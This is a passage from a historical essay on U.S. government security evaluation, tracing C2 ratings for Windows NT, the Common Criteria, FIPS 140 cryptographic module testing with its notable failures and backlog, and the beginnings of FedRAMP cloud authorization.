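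Military users also had trouble with labels. In an experiment with military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found a label-based system almost unusable. For example, the rule against writing to a lower level prevents someone working at Top Secret from sending an unclassified reply. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rule, but each exemption weakened the guarantee the labels were supposed to provide.

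B1 had more evaluations than the classes above it, with 24 from 1991 to 1998, although repeat evaluations also inflate that number. Vendors could often reach B1 by adapting an existing product. IBM told the National Academies committee that it planned to bring its major operating systems up to B1 but was reluctant to go further.

### The government's share of the market

According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the U.S. military was the world's most important single customer for computers from the 1940s onward. By 1991, according to the National Academies, most of the market consisted of private companies, individuals and agencies that handled unclassified data, and these buyers were unlikely to demand Orange Book grades. Rapid growth in retail sales had also further separated vendors from the people who used their products. Major vendors often earned half or more of their revenue abroad and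 also had private customers at home, so the U.S. government's share of their sales was probably well under half.

Consistent figures for that share over time are hard to find, so the decline is easier to infer than to measure. Federal purchases were still large in absolute terms. According to *Information Age Insecurity*, the government's information technology costs exceeded $25 billion in 1995.

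Much less of the money went to security. INPUT estimated the federal market for computer security at $609 million in fiscal 1992 and expected it to grow by about 5% a year, to $761 million in 1997. These figures exclude classified work and ordinary operating systems with built-in security, the products that the C2 rule affected most. INPUT also advised vendors to be cautious about Orange Book standards, because international criteria might partly replace them. A vendor considering a new evaluation in 1992 could not be sure that the grade would still matter when the evaluation was finished.

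Agencies' needs were changing too. Every agency that answered INPUT's survey said it needed network security, which the C2 requirements barely covered. INPUT put federal spending on network security, which it counted separately, at about $417 million and expected it to grow by 20% a year.

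## 1993–2014: What became of the evaluated systems

Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows, shows what a C2 rating meant in practice. Microsoft submitted it to the National Computer Security Center, the NSA office that graded products, in 1991, two years before the first version went on sale. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* says the company designed NT "from the ground up" to meet C2. That is a marketing claim, but the early application makes it believable.

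The evaluation began in early 1992 and took more than three years. Microsoft (1998) recalled that the Center was used to evaluating variants of Unix and that NT was much more complex than anything it had evaluated in many years. The company and the Center agreed to start with the core of the system on a few computer models and leave networking for later, so that NT could get a rating sooner. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* says that the company also left out some other components to save the NSA time, and that these would have passed.

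The Center's final evaluation report is dated 23 June 1995, and the rating followed on 31 July. It applied to NT 3.5 with the Service Pack 3 updates, running on two Compaq servers and one Digital machine, each standing alone. According to *Windows NT Network Security* (Kelley and Mayson, 1997), a guide for Energy Department sites, a site had to keep the computer off any network, remove or disable the floppy disk drives, and tighten the standard file permissions to comply.

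Microsoft had already released the next version, 3.51, in May. Customers who needed the rated version could order it from the company's direct sales line, according to Microsoft's *Availability of C2 Security Compliant Windows NT* (1996).

### The rated system and the one people ran

The Defense Department used NT on networked computers, which the rating did not cover. It had bought close to 100,000 copies in three years, according to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995). Some 1,400 people used NT on a top-secret network that served the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) planned to install it on every system connected to a 6,500-node network.

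Floppy drives also gave people a way around NT's access checks. At a Washington conference that spring, a security consultant started an NT computer from a floppy disk, then read, copied and deleted protected files without leaving a trace. NT can check access only while it is running, and a computer started from a floppy disk runs other software, which reads the hard drive directly. Restarting the machine this way therefore ended what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation.

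DISA had hired a contractor, I-NET, to review NT 3.5. I-NET concluded in its report of 16 June that this weakness made NT "incapable of providing the required C2 security features" for login, access control and auditing. Six weeks later, the Center gave NT a C2 rating. The findings are compatible because they concern different machines. The NSA told GCN, the trade newspaper that reported the story, that a system could earn a C2 rating only if it and its hardware prevented unauthorized starts from a floppy disk. The Compaq test machines met that condition because their floppy drives did not work.

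According to a Route Fifty article, DISA's chief information officer had approved the installations without knowing of I-NET's conclusions. She told GCN that her agency looked to the NSA for authority, and that the NSA had "just certified Windows NT as a C2 system". Microsoft, however, cautioned in a support article that no operating system is ever "C2 certified", because certification applies to a particular installation, including its hardware and surroundings.

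The department was also paying separately for protection that the rating presupposed. One supplier said it had sold defense customers more than 100,000 copies of a product that, among other things, prevented computers from starting from a floppy disk.

The Center rated a networked version, NT 4.0, in December 1999. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) lists servers and workstations in six roles, both networked and standalone. The conditions were still narrow. The rating covered only four Compaq models, and administrators following Microsoft's setup checklist had to set a power-on password, turn on the hardware's protection against unauthorized starts, and remove a standard network service. When it was rated, NT 4.0 had been on sale for more than three years, and Windows 2000 replaced it within three months.

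NSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* sensibly advised buyers to verify the version, configuration and rating behind any vendor's claim. When Microsoft announced the NT 4.0 rating, for example, it called C2 the highest rating that a general-purpose operating system could achieve, although Multics had earned the higher B2 rating fourteen years earlier.

### From national schemes to the Common Criteria

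Britain rated NT 4.0 in April 1999, seven months before the United States did. British government experts had tested it for more than a year under a European standard called ITSEC, according to Microsoft's *ITSEC Rating Confirms Security of Windows NT 4.0* (1999). Microsoft went through two long evaluations of the same product for roughly equivalent ratings. Lipner attributes this duplication to the Center's rule of accepting only American vendors, which led other countries to set up competing schemes.

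The Common Criteria were meant to spare vendors a separate evaluation in each country. NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998) describes a five-year project in which NIST and the NSA worked with security organizations from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Under the mutual recognition arrangement that followed, members accept one another's certificates. By 2014, Lipner counted 17 countries that carried out evaluations and nine more that accepted the results.

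An Orange Book class combined a fixed set of features with a fixed level of assurance. The Common Criteria let buyers and vendors choose the two separately, an approach similar to the MITRE menu proposal that Schell had defeated.

A protection profile is a standard list of requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. An agency or a group of buyers writes it without any particular product in mind. It describes the threats a product should withstand, the features it needs and the evidence the vendor must provide. The vendor then writes a "security target", which states what its own product does. It may base the target on a profile or write it from scratch.

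An evaluation assurance level indicates how thoroughly the examiners check those statements. The scale runs from EAL1, where they mainly test the features against the documentation, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. At EAL4, they also study the product's internal design and part of its source code. The scheme's designers thought EAL4 was the highest level a vendor could reach economically with an existing commercial product.

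A high level therefore does not mean that a product has many security features. A vendor could earn EAL4 for a product whose security target specified very little protection. But the new scheme would have been fairer to KVM/370, the high-security IBM system that faced a D rating because it could not tell some users apart. KVM/370 could have earned a high level for the separation it did enforce.

Daniel Faigin, a security evaluator, saw a drawback in this flexibility. He notes in *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013) that the Common Criteria did not explicitly require basics such as the protection of login data, as the Orange Book had, and that people assumed these basics were there anyway. The British government's *Certified Product List* also warned that an evaluation might cover only some of a product's security features, on specific platforms.

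In the American scheme, which NIST (2000) describes as a joint program with the NSA, third-party assessors also replaced the Center's own teams, and government-appointed validators reviewed their work. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) names SAIC as the laboratory. SAIC had helped Microsoft meet the documentation and testing requirements for NT 4.0. Anderson, who expected vendors to look for lenient laboratories, worried about this kind of relationship, though it does not show that SAIC was lenient.

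### The 2002 purchasing policy

According to NIST, the committee that succeeded NTISSC issued a new purchasing policy, NSTISSP No. 11, in January 2000. From January 2001, agencies were to prefer evaluated security products for national security systems. From 1 July 2002, any commercial security product they bought for these systems had to have passed a Common Criteria evaluation or, for encryption, NIST's FIPS 140 validation. The policy also covered products with security features but a different main purpose, such as operating systems.

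The new policy was stricter than the C2 rule, which agencies could meet with unevaluated products, because it made evaluation a condition of purchase. Mutual recognition probably made this requirement easier to defend when losing bidders objected, because vendors could now earn a certificate in several countries and no longer had to go through the American government.

The policy was otherwise modest. The official summary quoted in TaoSecurity's *Common Criteria* (2005) names no minimum assurance level. For agencies' other systems, the summary says only that they "may wish to consider" evaluated products. The policy applied to new purchases, whereas the C2 deadline had covered computers already in use.

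Shortly before the deadline, Route Fifty's *Uncle Sam gets tough on rule governing info assurance buys* (2002) reported that contractors had taken notice and were hearing that they could no longer add security to a finished system. A Defense Department spokeswoman said the policy would ensure "that whatever we use is vetted for security". In October 2002, according to *MILS Security FAQs* (2007), the department required all security products in its own systems to comply.

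Private companies showed much less interest. Rothke (2001), in *The Orange Book is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?*, observed that corporate America was ignoring the new criteria as it had ignored the old ones. He thought they were too general to help anyone configure a particular firewall or server.

### Whether evaluated products were safer

In 2003 the White House's National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace called for a review of whether the American evaluation program was dealing adequately with flaws in commercial software. The Institute for Defense Analyses carried out the review. Lipner writes that by 2005 some national schemes were questioning whether the evaluation process was effective.

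The early Common Criteria evaluations kept much of the Orange Book's method, including its heavy demand for design documents. From the late 1990s, a growing number of independent researchers looked for flaws in commercial products and demonstrated them in public. According to Lipner, their work showed that evaluated products fared no better under attack than other products. He cites a talk that D. J. Martin gave at the 2008 international Common Criteria conference, on the plans of the board that develops the criteria.

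Lipner gives no figures for this finding, and a fair comparison would be hard. Almost every commercial operating system had been through a C2 evaluation, which left few unevaluated ones to compare them with. Widely used products attract the most attackers, and their vendors have the most reason to seek a certificate, so evaluated products could look worse than others even if evaluation helped. Attackers also face products as customers configure them, often with network connections and services that the evaluation left out. The finding is therefore better evidence that a certificate gave customers little protection than that the examiners' work was useless.

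A C2 evaluation required far less testing than the evaluation that uncovered flaws in Multics, and vendors spent much of their effort on paperwork. Faigin points out that they wrote the documents after the product was finished, which "doesn't improve assurance".

In a position statement that Lipner summarizes, the American scheme declared on 17 March 2014 that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. From then on, laboratories would run tightly specified tests on particular features.

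This was the judgment of administrators, and Lipner reports no calculation of costs or benefits behind it. It still deserves weight, because the scheme was abandoning what had been the Center's main work, and its staff had firsthand experience of many such evaluations. But vendors had complained for decades that evaluations took too long, so the decision may partly reflect a wish for faster ones. By adopting narrow tests, the scheme also gave up most of what the Orange Book meant by assurance. A test can confirm that the audit log records a failed login, but not that an attacker cannot bypass the log.

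### The dispute over the Orange Book

Lipner concludes that the negatives of the Orange Book appear to outweigh the positives. He credits it with making vendors more aware of security and, after twenty years, getting governments to cooperate on evaluation. He counts against it the effort that researchers and vendors spent on mandatory access control, excessive documentation and discretionary features that customers never used. He had a personal stake in the subject, having cancelled Digital's A1 system and later created Microsoft's process for secure development, a different answer to the same problem.

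Roger Schell and David Bell blame the government, which they say asked industry for high-assurance systems and then failed to buy them. Schell had been the Center's deputy director, and Bell had helped write the mathematical model behind the rules for security labels.

Much of the record supports them, including SCOMP's poor sales and the agencies that waived security terms in their own tenders. Even the NSA, which the Center had been part of for eighteen years by 1999, was a hesitant customer. In a copy of its list of frequently asked questions from that year, the agency said that it expected evaluated products to become the foundation of its own systems and that it "is developing policy towards that end".

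Steadier government buying might well have kept a few of these products on the market. It is much less likely to have changed the systems everybody else used, because private companies had little use for security labels. By 2014, Lipner could find only one high-assurance product from the period still on sale, an updated SCOMP. Versions of Solaris and Linux with mandatory controls existed, but he saw little sign of their use outside specialized national security work. Schell and Bell are probably right about why the high-assurance products failed, but their argument does not show that the government could have made such products standard.

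Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the C2 features without government demand. Microsoft's other products offer a rough comparison. Rothke places Windows 95 and 98, which Microsoft sold mainly to consumers, in the Orange Book's lowest class along with MS-DOS. Microsoft knew how to build access controls, since it was selling NT in the same years. But NT was also aimed at businesses whose employees shared files and servers, so the comparison cannot show whether Microsoft added the features to meet government demand or business demand.

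Novell, whose NetWare was a popular system for office networks, began its own C2 evaluation in 1995. Microsoft told customers that NetWare 4.1 could not meet C2 without an extra circuit card in every workstation to supply the required login and access controls. Microsoft had an interest in criticizing a competitor, but if its description is even roughly accurate, a product could succeed with business customers in the mid-1990s without the full set of C2 protections. Novell's evaluation and Microsoft's criticism also suggest that both companies thought the rating was worth competing for.

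People who took part in the evaluations tend to credit the Orange Book with more than the features it required. Faigin considers C2 one of the factors behind NT's stronger security. A veteran of the period, replying to his essay, calls the evaluation process "essentially a failure" as a source of usable products. But he or she also believes that engineers who learned about security from the Center's teams took that knowledge from company to company and improved products in a way that market pressure never would have. This is plausible but hard to check, and it comes from someone who is proud of the work.

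Neither the ratings nor ordinary customers, however, did much to get vendors to pay for assurance in the 1990s. Faigin's explanation is that "people don't pay for invisible assurance". Public demonstrations of flaws made the lack of assurance easier to see. Microsoft later required security reviews and testing throughout its development work, under the program Lipner led, although no purchasing rule obliged it to.

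## 1994–2026: FIPS 140 and the testing of cryptographic modules

Lipner's doubts about outside certification did not extend to encryption. The federal rule for encryption products is FIPS 140, one of the Federal Information Processing Standards that NIST writes for government computer systems. FIPS 140-1 dates from January 1994. NIST replaced it with FIPS 140-2 in May 2001, and the Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019.

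FIPS 140 applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware, software or firmware that performs encryption, signing and key handling inside a product. When an agency decides that unclassified data needs encryption, it has to use a validated module, one officially found to meet the standard after laboratory testing. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted by any other module counts as "unprotected plaintext" for compliance purposes, however strong the encryption is.

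FIPS 140-1 originally let the head of an agency waive the requirement if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cost too much. Agencies could also grant themselves exceptions under "C2 by '92". The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 left no provision for waivers, which made validation mandatory (Vassilev, Feldman and Witte, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, 2014).

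### What the laboratory tests

Testing starts with the module boundary, a line that the vendor draws around the part of the product that does the cryptography. In a messaging program, the module might be a single software library, while the screens, the contact list and the code that decides when to encrypt a message lie outside it. The laboratory examines what is inside. A smaller module is easier to examine thoroughly, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism, but it leaves more of the product untested.

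FIPS 140-2 set requirements in eleven areas, including key management, physical security and the roles of the people who operate the module. It graded modules at four levels:

| Level | Physical protection | Control over operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality hardware; nothing for pure software | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Operators prove that they hold a role, such as administrator |
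| 3 | Strong enclosure; the module erases its keys if someone opens a cover | Each operator proves an individual identity |
| 4 | The module detects intrusion from any direction and guards against abnormal voltage and temperature | As level 3; FIPS 140-3 adds a second proof of identity |

A higher FIPS 140 level mostly means better protection against someone with physical access to the device. Modules at every level use the same approved algorithms, so a higher level does not mean stronger encryption.

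Algorithms are the easiest part to check, because each input has only one correct output. In a known-answer test, the examiner gives the module a fixed key and message and compares the output with the correct one. NIST's standard for the AES cipher includes a sample key and a 16-byte message whose encrypted form begins 69c4e0d8. A programming error anywhere in the cipher will almost certainly produce a different result. The laboratory runs many such cases, including long chains in which each output becomes the next input.

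The module also has to test itself after it leaves the laboratory. Under FIPS 140-2, it ran known-answer tests each time it started and checked that nobody had altered its code. Other self-tests follow particular operations, such as creating a key pair, after which the module checks that the public and private keys work together. A module that fails a self-test has to stop encrypting.

For everything else, examiners depend more on judgment. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* divides their work into reading the vendor's documents, inspecting source code, running the module and testing its physical security. In one physical test, they check whether someone can peel off a tamper-evident sticker without leaving a trace.

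### From laboratory to certificate

NIST and its Canadian counterpart set up the validation program in July 1995. Vendors pay private laboratories, which the government accredits, to assess their modules. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the vendor chooses a laboratory and hands over the module with its documents, including a public "security policy" that describes the module and how to operate it. One such policy, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *HPE Go Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), is 88 pages long.

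If the module fails a requirement, the laboratory works with the vendor until the problem is fixed. It then sends a report to the government, whose reviewers return questions. Once they are satisfied, they issue a certificate and add the module to a public list. Buyers have to check for themselves that the version on offer is the one listed.

Anderson's warning about lenient laboratories applies here, but the program limits the damage. Examiners work from a published list of tests, so different laboratories should reach the same result, and government staff review every report. That review later became a bottleneck.

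### How many flaws the testing found

The best evidence for FIPS 140 is the number of mistakes that laboratories caught before products reached customers. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reported figures that the program's director, Annabelle Lee, gave at a conference that October. Of 164 modules submitted, 80 had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. Of 332 algorithm implementations, 88 had security flaws.

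Later figures for modules were similar. NIST's 2011 handout *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* reported that 61% of modules had security flaws that were corrected during testing. Vassilev and colleagues put the share at about half in 2014. For algorithms, however, the share fell from 27% in 2002 to 8% in 2011, according to a companion NIST handout. Vendors can run known-answer tests themselves before they go to the laboratory, which may explain much of the improvement. They may also have reused code that had already passed.

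NIST concluded in the 2011 handout that without the program, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Vendors bring modules to the laboratory partly to find out what is wrong, and might have fixed some of the flaws without the program. The figures come from the laboratories and the agency that runs the program. They do not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used, and they leave out flaws that the testing missed.

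Even so, this is better evidence than anything the Orange Book produced. When a laboratory finds a broken random number generator and gets it repaired, the product improves for every customer who buys the repaired version. The program also reached far more products. By June 2011, NIST had issued 1,572 FIPS 140 certificates to more than 350 vendors, compared with 76 completed Orange Book evaluations.

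### How the rule spread

Part of the reason for these numbers is that one module can serve many products. NIST noted in a 2011 handout that a small number of modules might be used in hundreds of products. A company that supplies a cryptographic library can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, and a company that uses the library avoids most of that cost. An operating system vendor seeking a B2 rating had no similar way to reduce the cost of evaluation.

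The rule also reached buyers it did not originally bind. Canada accepted the same certificates from the start. Vassilev and colleagues call FIPS 140-2 the de facto standard in places such as Japan and Korea, and mention voluntary adoption by other industries and by state and local governments. Banks encountered it through the payment card industry, whose rules for handling PINs accept either devices validated at FIPS 140-2 Level 3 or devices approved by the industry itself. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission requires validated modules in voting systems submitted under its latest guidelines.

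Defense contractors must use validated modules to keep controlled unclassified information confidential, as Miller explains in *FIPS-Validated Encryption for CMMC*. In 2026, the Department of Defense suspended the planned expansion of outside assessments, but its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* kept the underlying security requirements in force.

FIPS 140 now affects ordinary software such as Go, a programming language from Google that many cloud services use. Until 2025, Go programmers who needed to comply with the standard had to rely on unsupported workarounds. *The FIPS 140-3 Go Cryptographic Module* (Valsorda, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2025) reports that these caused safety problems and held back new releases. With version 1.24, released in February 2025, the developers turned Go's own cryptography packages into a module and submitted it for validation.

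Everybody who writes in Go now uses packages prepared for laboratory testing, whether or not they sell to the government. The special FIPS mode, with its self-tests and restrictions, is optional, and Go's *FIPS 140-3 Compliance* advises programmers who don't need it to leave it off. Valsorda and colleagues were unenthusiastic about the standard, which they said "doesn't necessarily improve security". But they did the work because regulated customers were adopting Go and needed it, which is close to what a procurement mandate is supposed to achieve.

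### The USB drives with one unlocking code

In early 2010, the German security firm SySS showed how to open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives had Level 2 validations and encrypted files with AES. To unlock a drive, its owner typed a password into a Windows program, which checked the password and then sent the drive a code. This code was the same for every password and every drive of that type. SySS wrote a tool that made the program send the code no matter what the user typed. Kingston recalled its drives, and the other two companies issued software updates.

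The validation covered the encryption inside the drive, which worked. In its initial analysis, NIST correctly blamed the Windows program, which was outside the validated module. This was a weak defense, because Level 2 requires a module to check who is operating it, and a drive that opens for one fixed code barely does so. The vendors had left the password check outside the module's boundary, so the weakest part of the product went untested, and a thief who found a drive could still exploit it.

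### The random number generator that could not run

OpenSSL is a free cryptographic library used by a large share of the internet's servers. Its validated module included Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST had approved in 2006 and the National Security Agency had promoted. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can often work out the cryptographic keys made from it.

Dual_EC used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number gives another point. At each step, the generator held a secret number s. It put out most of the first coordinate of the point sQ and used the first coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d such that P = dQ. That person could then proceed as follows:

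1. Take one block of output and guess the 16 missing bits, which leaves about 65,000 candidates for the point sQ.
2. Multiply each candidate by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. Read off the next secret number from sP, and check it against the generator's next output.

All later output would then be predictable. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In September 2013, after press reports based on leaked NSA documents, NIST advised against using the generator.

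That December, Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validations, announced that two academic researchers, Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green, had found a bug in the validated module's Dual_EC code. The bug made the code fail whenever a program tried to use it. Because nobody had complained, Marquess concluded that nobody had been using the generator.

The code had passed its known-answer tests because it calculated the right numbers under test conditions, but the testing did not establish that the generator would run in ordinary use. The laboratory was not supposed to assess whether the algorithm was trustworthy, since NIST had approved it. If the software had worked, the validation would have correctly certified a generator that NIST was by then telling people to avoid, so the bug accidentally protected users. OpenSSL removed the generator instead of repairing it.

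### The smart cards with weak keys

In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues published an attack on RSA keys generated by a software library from Infineon, a German chip manufacturer. The library was in smart cards, security chips for computers and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Products that used it had FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates.

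An RSA public key is the product N of two large secret prime numbers, p and q. It is secure only if nobody can work out p and q from N. The Infineon library saved time by choosing primes of a special form:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first few dozen or more primes, depending on the key size, and only k and a vary. This form allowed far fewer possible primes than random choice would have. According to the researchers, a 256-bit prime from the library contained only about 99 bits of randomness.

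Vulnerable keys were also easy to identify from the public key alone. Both primes leave a remainder that is a power of 65537 when divided by M, so N does too, and almost no ordinary key has that property. An attacker who found such a key could guess a and use a known mathematical method to find the rest of p. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key, then the usual size, would take about 140 years on one processor core. Doing that work on many rented machines would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Breaking a 1024-bit key would cost less than $100.

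Each key looked fine on its own. Its factors were prime and had the right length, and the public and private keys worked together, which is the only thing the self-test for new keys checks. The flaw was in how the library chose the primes. A thorough review of the method could have caught it, and so could a statistical test on a large number of keys, which is how the researchers found the pattern without seeing Infineon's code. Because Infineon kept the method secret, other cryptographers did not notice the flaw during the years when the cards were on sale.

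### Why random numbers were hard to test

The OpenSSL and Infineon failures both involved random numbers. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) mentions a later failure that also did, in certified YubiKeys, which are small devices for logging in. In 2019, the manufacturer found that data left over from the required self-tests was making the first random values after start-up partly predictable. As a result, the FIPS model was weaker than the consumer model.

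A cipher has one correct output for each input, but a random number generator's output should be unpredictable. Testing the generator means showing that no pattern exists, a negative requirement of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder described. Lipner's exception for encryption is therefore a little too broad. Outside testing has worked well for algorithms but less well for the keys they depend on. NIST has since added a separate validation for entropy sources, the parts of a module that supply its raw randomness.

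Some products also fail because they don't run in the configuration the laboratory tested. In 2013, researchers broke the secret keys on identity cards issued in Taiwan, which would have let an attacker impersonate citizens. Vassilev and colleagues report that the cards worked properly in their validated mode, but that a factory error had left them outside it, so citizens had certified cards with weak keys.

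Buyers may also turn off the tested configuration on purpose. 808bits quotes an unnamed sales engineer as saying that more than 90% of customers who bought validated hardware security modules (devices that store keys and use them without releasing them) ran them with FIPS mode disabled. The figure is hearsay from a single vendor, but if it is accurate, many customers pay for the certificate and don't use the configuration it covers.

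Code around the module can also be insecure. Ryan Hurst, a security specialist who has put the public validation records into a searchable dataset, gives an example in Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*. Several validated devices rely on U-Boot, a program that loads other software at start-up and sometimes checks its signature first. Researchers at the security firm Binarly found flaws in how U-Boot read the files it was checking, before and around the signature check, although the cryptography itself was sound. Hurst advises Binarly and so has an interest in the result, but it is consistent with what happened to the USB drives.

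### Validated code and security patches

Like a C2 rating, a FIPS 140 certificate covers only one version of a product. When someone finds a flaw in a validated module, the vendor can often fix it within days, but the fixed version is not yet validated. A federal customer must then choose between the validated version, which attackers may know how to break, and the fixed one, which federal policy treats as providing no protection.

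Many vendors seem to leave their validated code alone. According to *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, on Unmitigated Risk, Hurst found that 324 of 415 modules validated under FIPS 140-3, or 78%, showed no public update after their first validation. Not all 324 necessarily have unrepaired flaws, since some were new and others may have needed no repair. But vendors do have an incentive to leave flaws in place. Peter Hesse, replying to the essay, wrote that a vendor who changes the code faces an expensive new validation that takes a year or more, so leaving a bug alone is cheaper.

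NIST's rules provide shorter reviews for limited changes, including fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities. For these fixes, the laboratory checks the change and the module keeps its original expiry date. This helps with urgent repairs, but a vendor still needs a laboratory and a government reviewer before the new version counts as validated.

The shortcuts can also give vendors a reason to hold back unrelated security fixes. When NIST retired some older random number generators, it offered to waive its review fee for vendors who replaced them, but only if the submission contained no other security updates. This condition kept the review simple.

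Go's developers have reduced the problem by separating the cryptographic module from the rest of the language. A programmer can use the newest version of Go with an older, frozen copy of the module, so everything else receives security fixes while the validated module stays the same. Fixing a flaw in the module would still require a new approval.

A more ambitious approach is to automate the review. NIST already uses automated tests for algorithms, and in 2021 it invited companies to help extend them to whole modules. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial system that accepts test evidence in a standard format, identifies what is missing and can issue a trial certificate. The first phase covers only software at Level 1. As of September 2024, the team was still working on methods for testing modules as they run,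 and the trial server could not yet handle evidence from source code. Hesse would go further and have NIST test algorithms automatically after every fix, then publish how out of date each certificate is.

### The backlog

The government's review became the slowest part of the process. NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" in September 2020, just as it began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3. The new version made few major technical changes, but it replaced NIST's text with an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and this changed many procedures. Reviewers had to learn the new process while clearing submissions under the old one. NIST says vendors, laboratories and reviewers now have too few staff for the number and complexity of modules.

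In June 2024, NIST began issuing interim validations, which last two years instead of five, for modules submitted before January 2024. NIST says this "greatly ramped up" its processing. In slides from October 2025, Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, argued that interim validations had not shortened the wait by much. He counted seven validations in August and September and estimated that the whole program had about 15 staff. The program was then planning faster reviews for simple modules, which would cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

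That did not happen on time. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, counted 285 modules in government review and 234 in laboratory testing. Only 614 had completed a FIPS 140-3 validation. The lists that NIST publishes, with two earlier laboratory counts archived by sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), show how the numbers changed:

| Date | In government review | In laboratory testing |
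|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 236 | |
| February 2026 | | 218 |
| May 2026 | | 231 |
| July 2026 | 285 | 234 |
| Late November 2026 | 181 | 226 |

By late November, the government's part of the backlog had shrunk considerably. NIST's review list, updated on 30 November, names 172 of the 181 modules on it. Of these, 69 were under review and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer the reviewers' comments. Another 13 were waiting for a review to begin, four of them since 2025. A review can't start until the laboratory pays NIST's fee, so the reviewers may not have caused even these delays.

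Certificate numbers also suggest that reviews sped up. NIST had reached number 5247 by early May 2026 and at least 5601 by early December, or about 50 certificates a month. Some are for copies of a module that another company sells under its own name, which take little work to approve. Even so, the rate is well above the seven certificates that Lawlor counted over two months.

Go's module benefited from this. The first version was in the government's queue by July 2025 and had its certificate by 6 May 2026, according to *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) by Geomys, the company that manages the validation. A newer version had entered the queue by then. NIST lists its certificate as expiring on 12 November 2031, which implies that it was issued in November 2026, about six months after the update.

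### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

On 21 September 2026, NIST moved the last active FIPS 140-2 certificates to its Historical list. Agencies may keep using the affected modules in existing systems but not in new ones. They must remove any module whose certificate NIST has revoked. The deadline had been public for years, but hundreds of replacements were still being tested, so many vendors had no validated module to move to.

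Agencies began making allowances before the date arrived. In July, FedRAMP gave cloud providers three options: switch to a validated FIPS 140-3 module, stay on the Historical module, or move early to a new module still waiting for its certificate. Providers who took either of the last two had to record the choice as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP said the backlog was NIST's problem and declined to help providers choose. The third option accepts a module that, under NIST's rule, counts as offering no protection.

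The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) took a similar approach to voting machines in June. A module that was active when a manufacturer began development could become Historical before certification was finished, and replacing it then would be slow and expensive. The commission therefore agreed to consider Historical modules case by case for systems submitted before 1 January 2027, if the manufacturer justified the choice in writing and showed that the cryptography still met current NIST guidance. For systems submitted from that date, it will accept only active modules.

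These allowances look much like the waivers that Congress abolished in 2002. They are narrower than the C2 exceptions, since they apply only to modules that have passed a test or are being tested, and the commission's allowance has an end date. But they suggest that even a strict rule needs some flexibility when the government cannot test products as fast as vendors make them.

The delay matters most for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. In April 2025, OpenSSL released two of the new algorithms, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026) reports that OpenSSL's module with the same algorithms received a certificate only in November 2026, about 19 months later. By December, 23 of the 854 module records in his dataset covered at least one of these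 algorithms. Outside regulated systems, browsers and ordinary copies of OpenSSL already used post-quantum key agreement.

A certificate for OpenSSL does not immediately help an agency that runs a finished product. Some manufacturers build the library into their program, so updating OpenSSL on the same computer does not update the program's copy. The agency has to wait for the manufacturer to adopt the validated module, test it and ship a new version. Hurst warns that organizations required to migrate can end up with "a deadline and no way to meet it". The rule was meant to guarantee good cryptography, but it has kept these buyers waiting for improvements that everybody else could already use.

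## 2011–2026: FedRAMP and the authorization of cloud services

A FIPS 140 certificate covers one fixed version of one component of a product. A cloud service is harder to examine because it runs on the vendor's computers and the vendor can change it at any time. In 2010, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to move to cloud services where feasible. Each agency then had to review every service it wanted to use, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently.

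OMB created FedRAMP in December 2011 so that every agency could reuse a single review. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, houses the program. Agencies had to use it for nearly all cloud services and had until June 2014 to bring existing services into compliance. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022.

### How authorization works

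The vendor first classifies its service as low (a breach could cause limited harm), moderate (serious harm), or high (severe to catastrophic harm). Each level has a baseline, a list of security controls that the service must have. According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), 76% of the authorizations that major agencies were using in April 2023 were at the moderate level and 17% at the high level.

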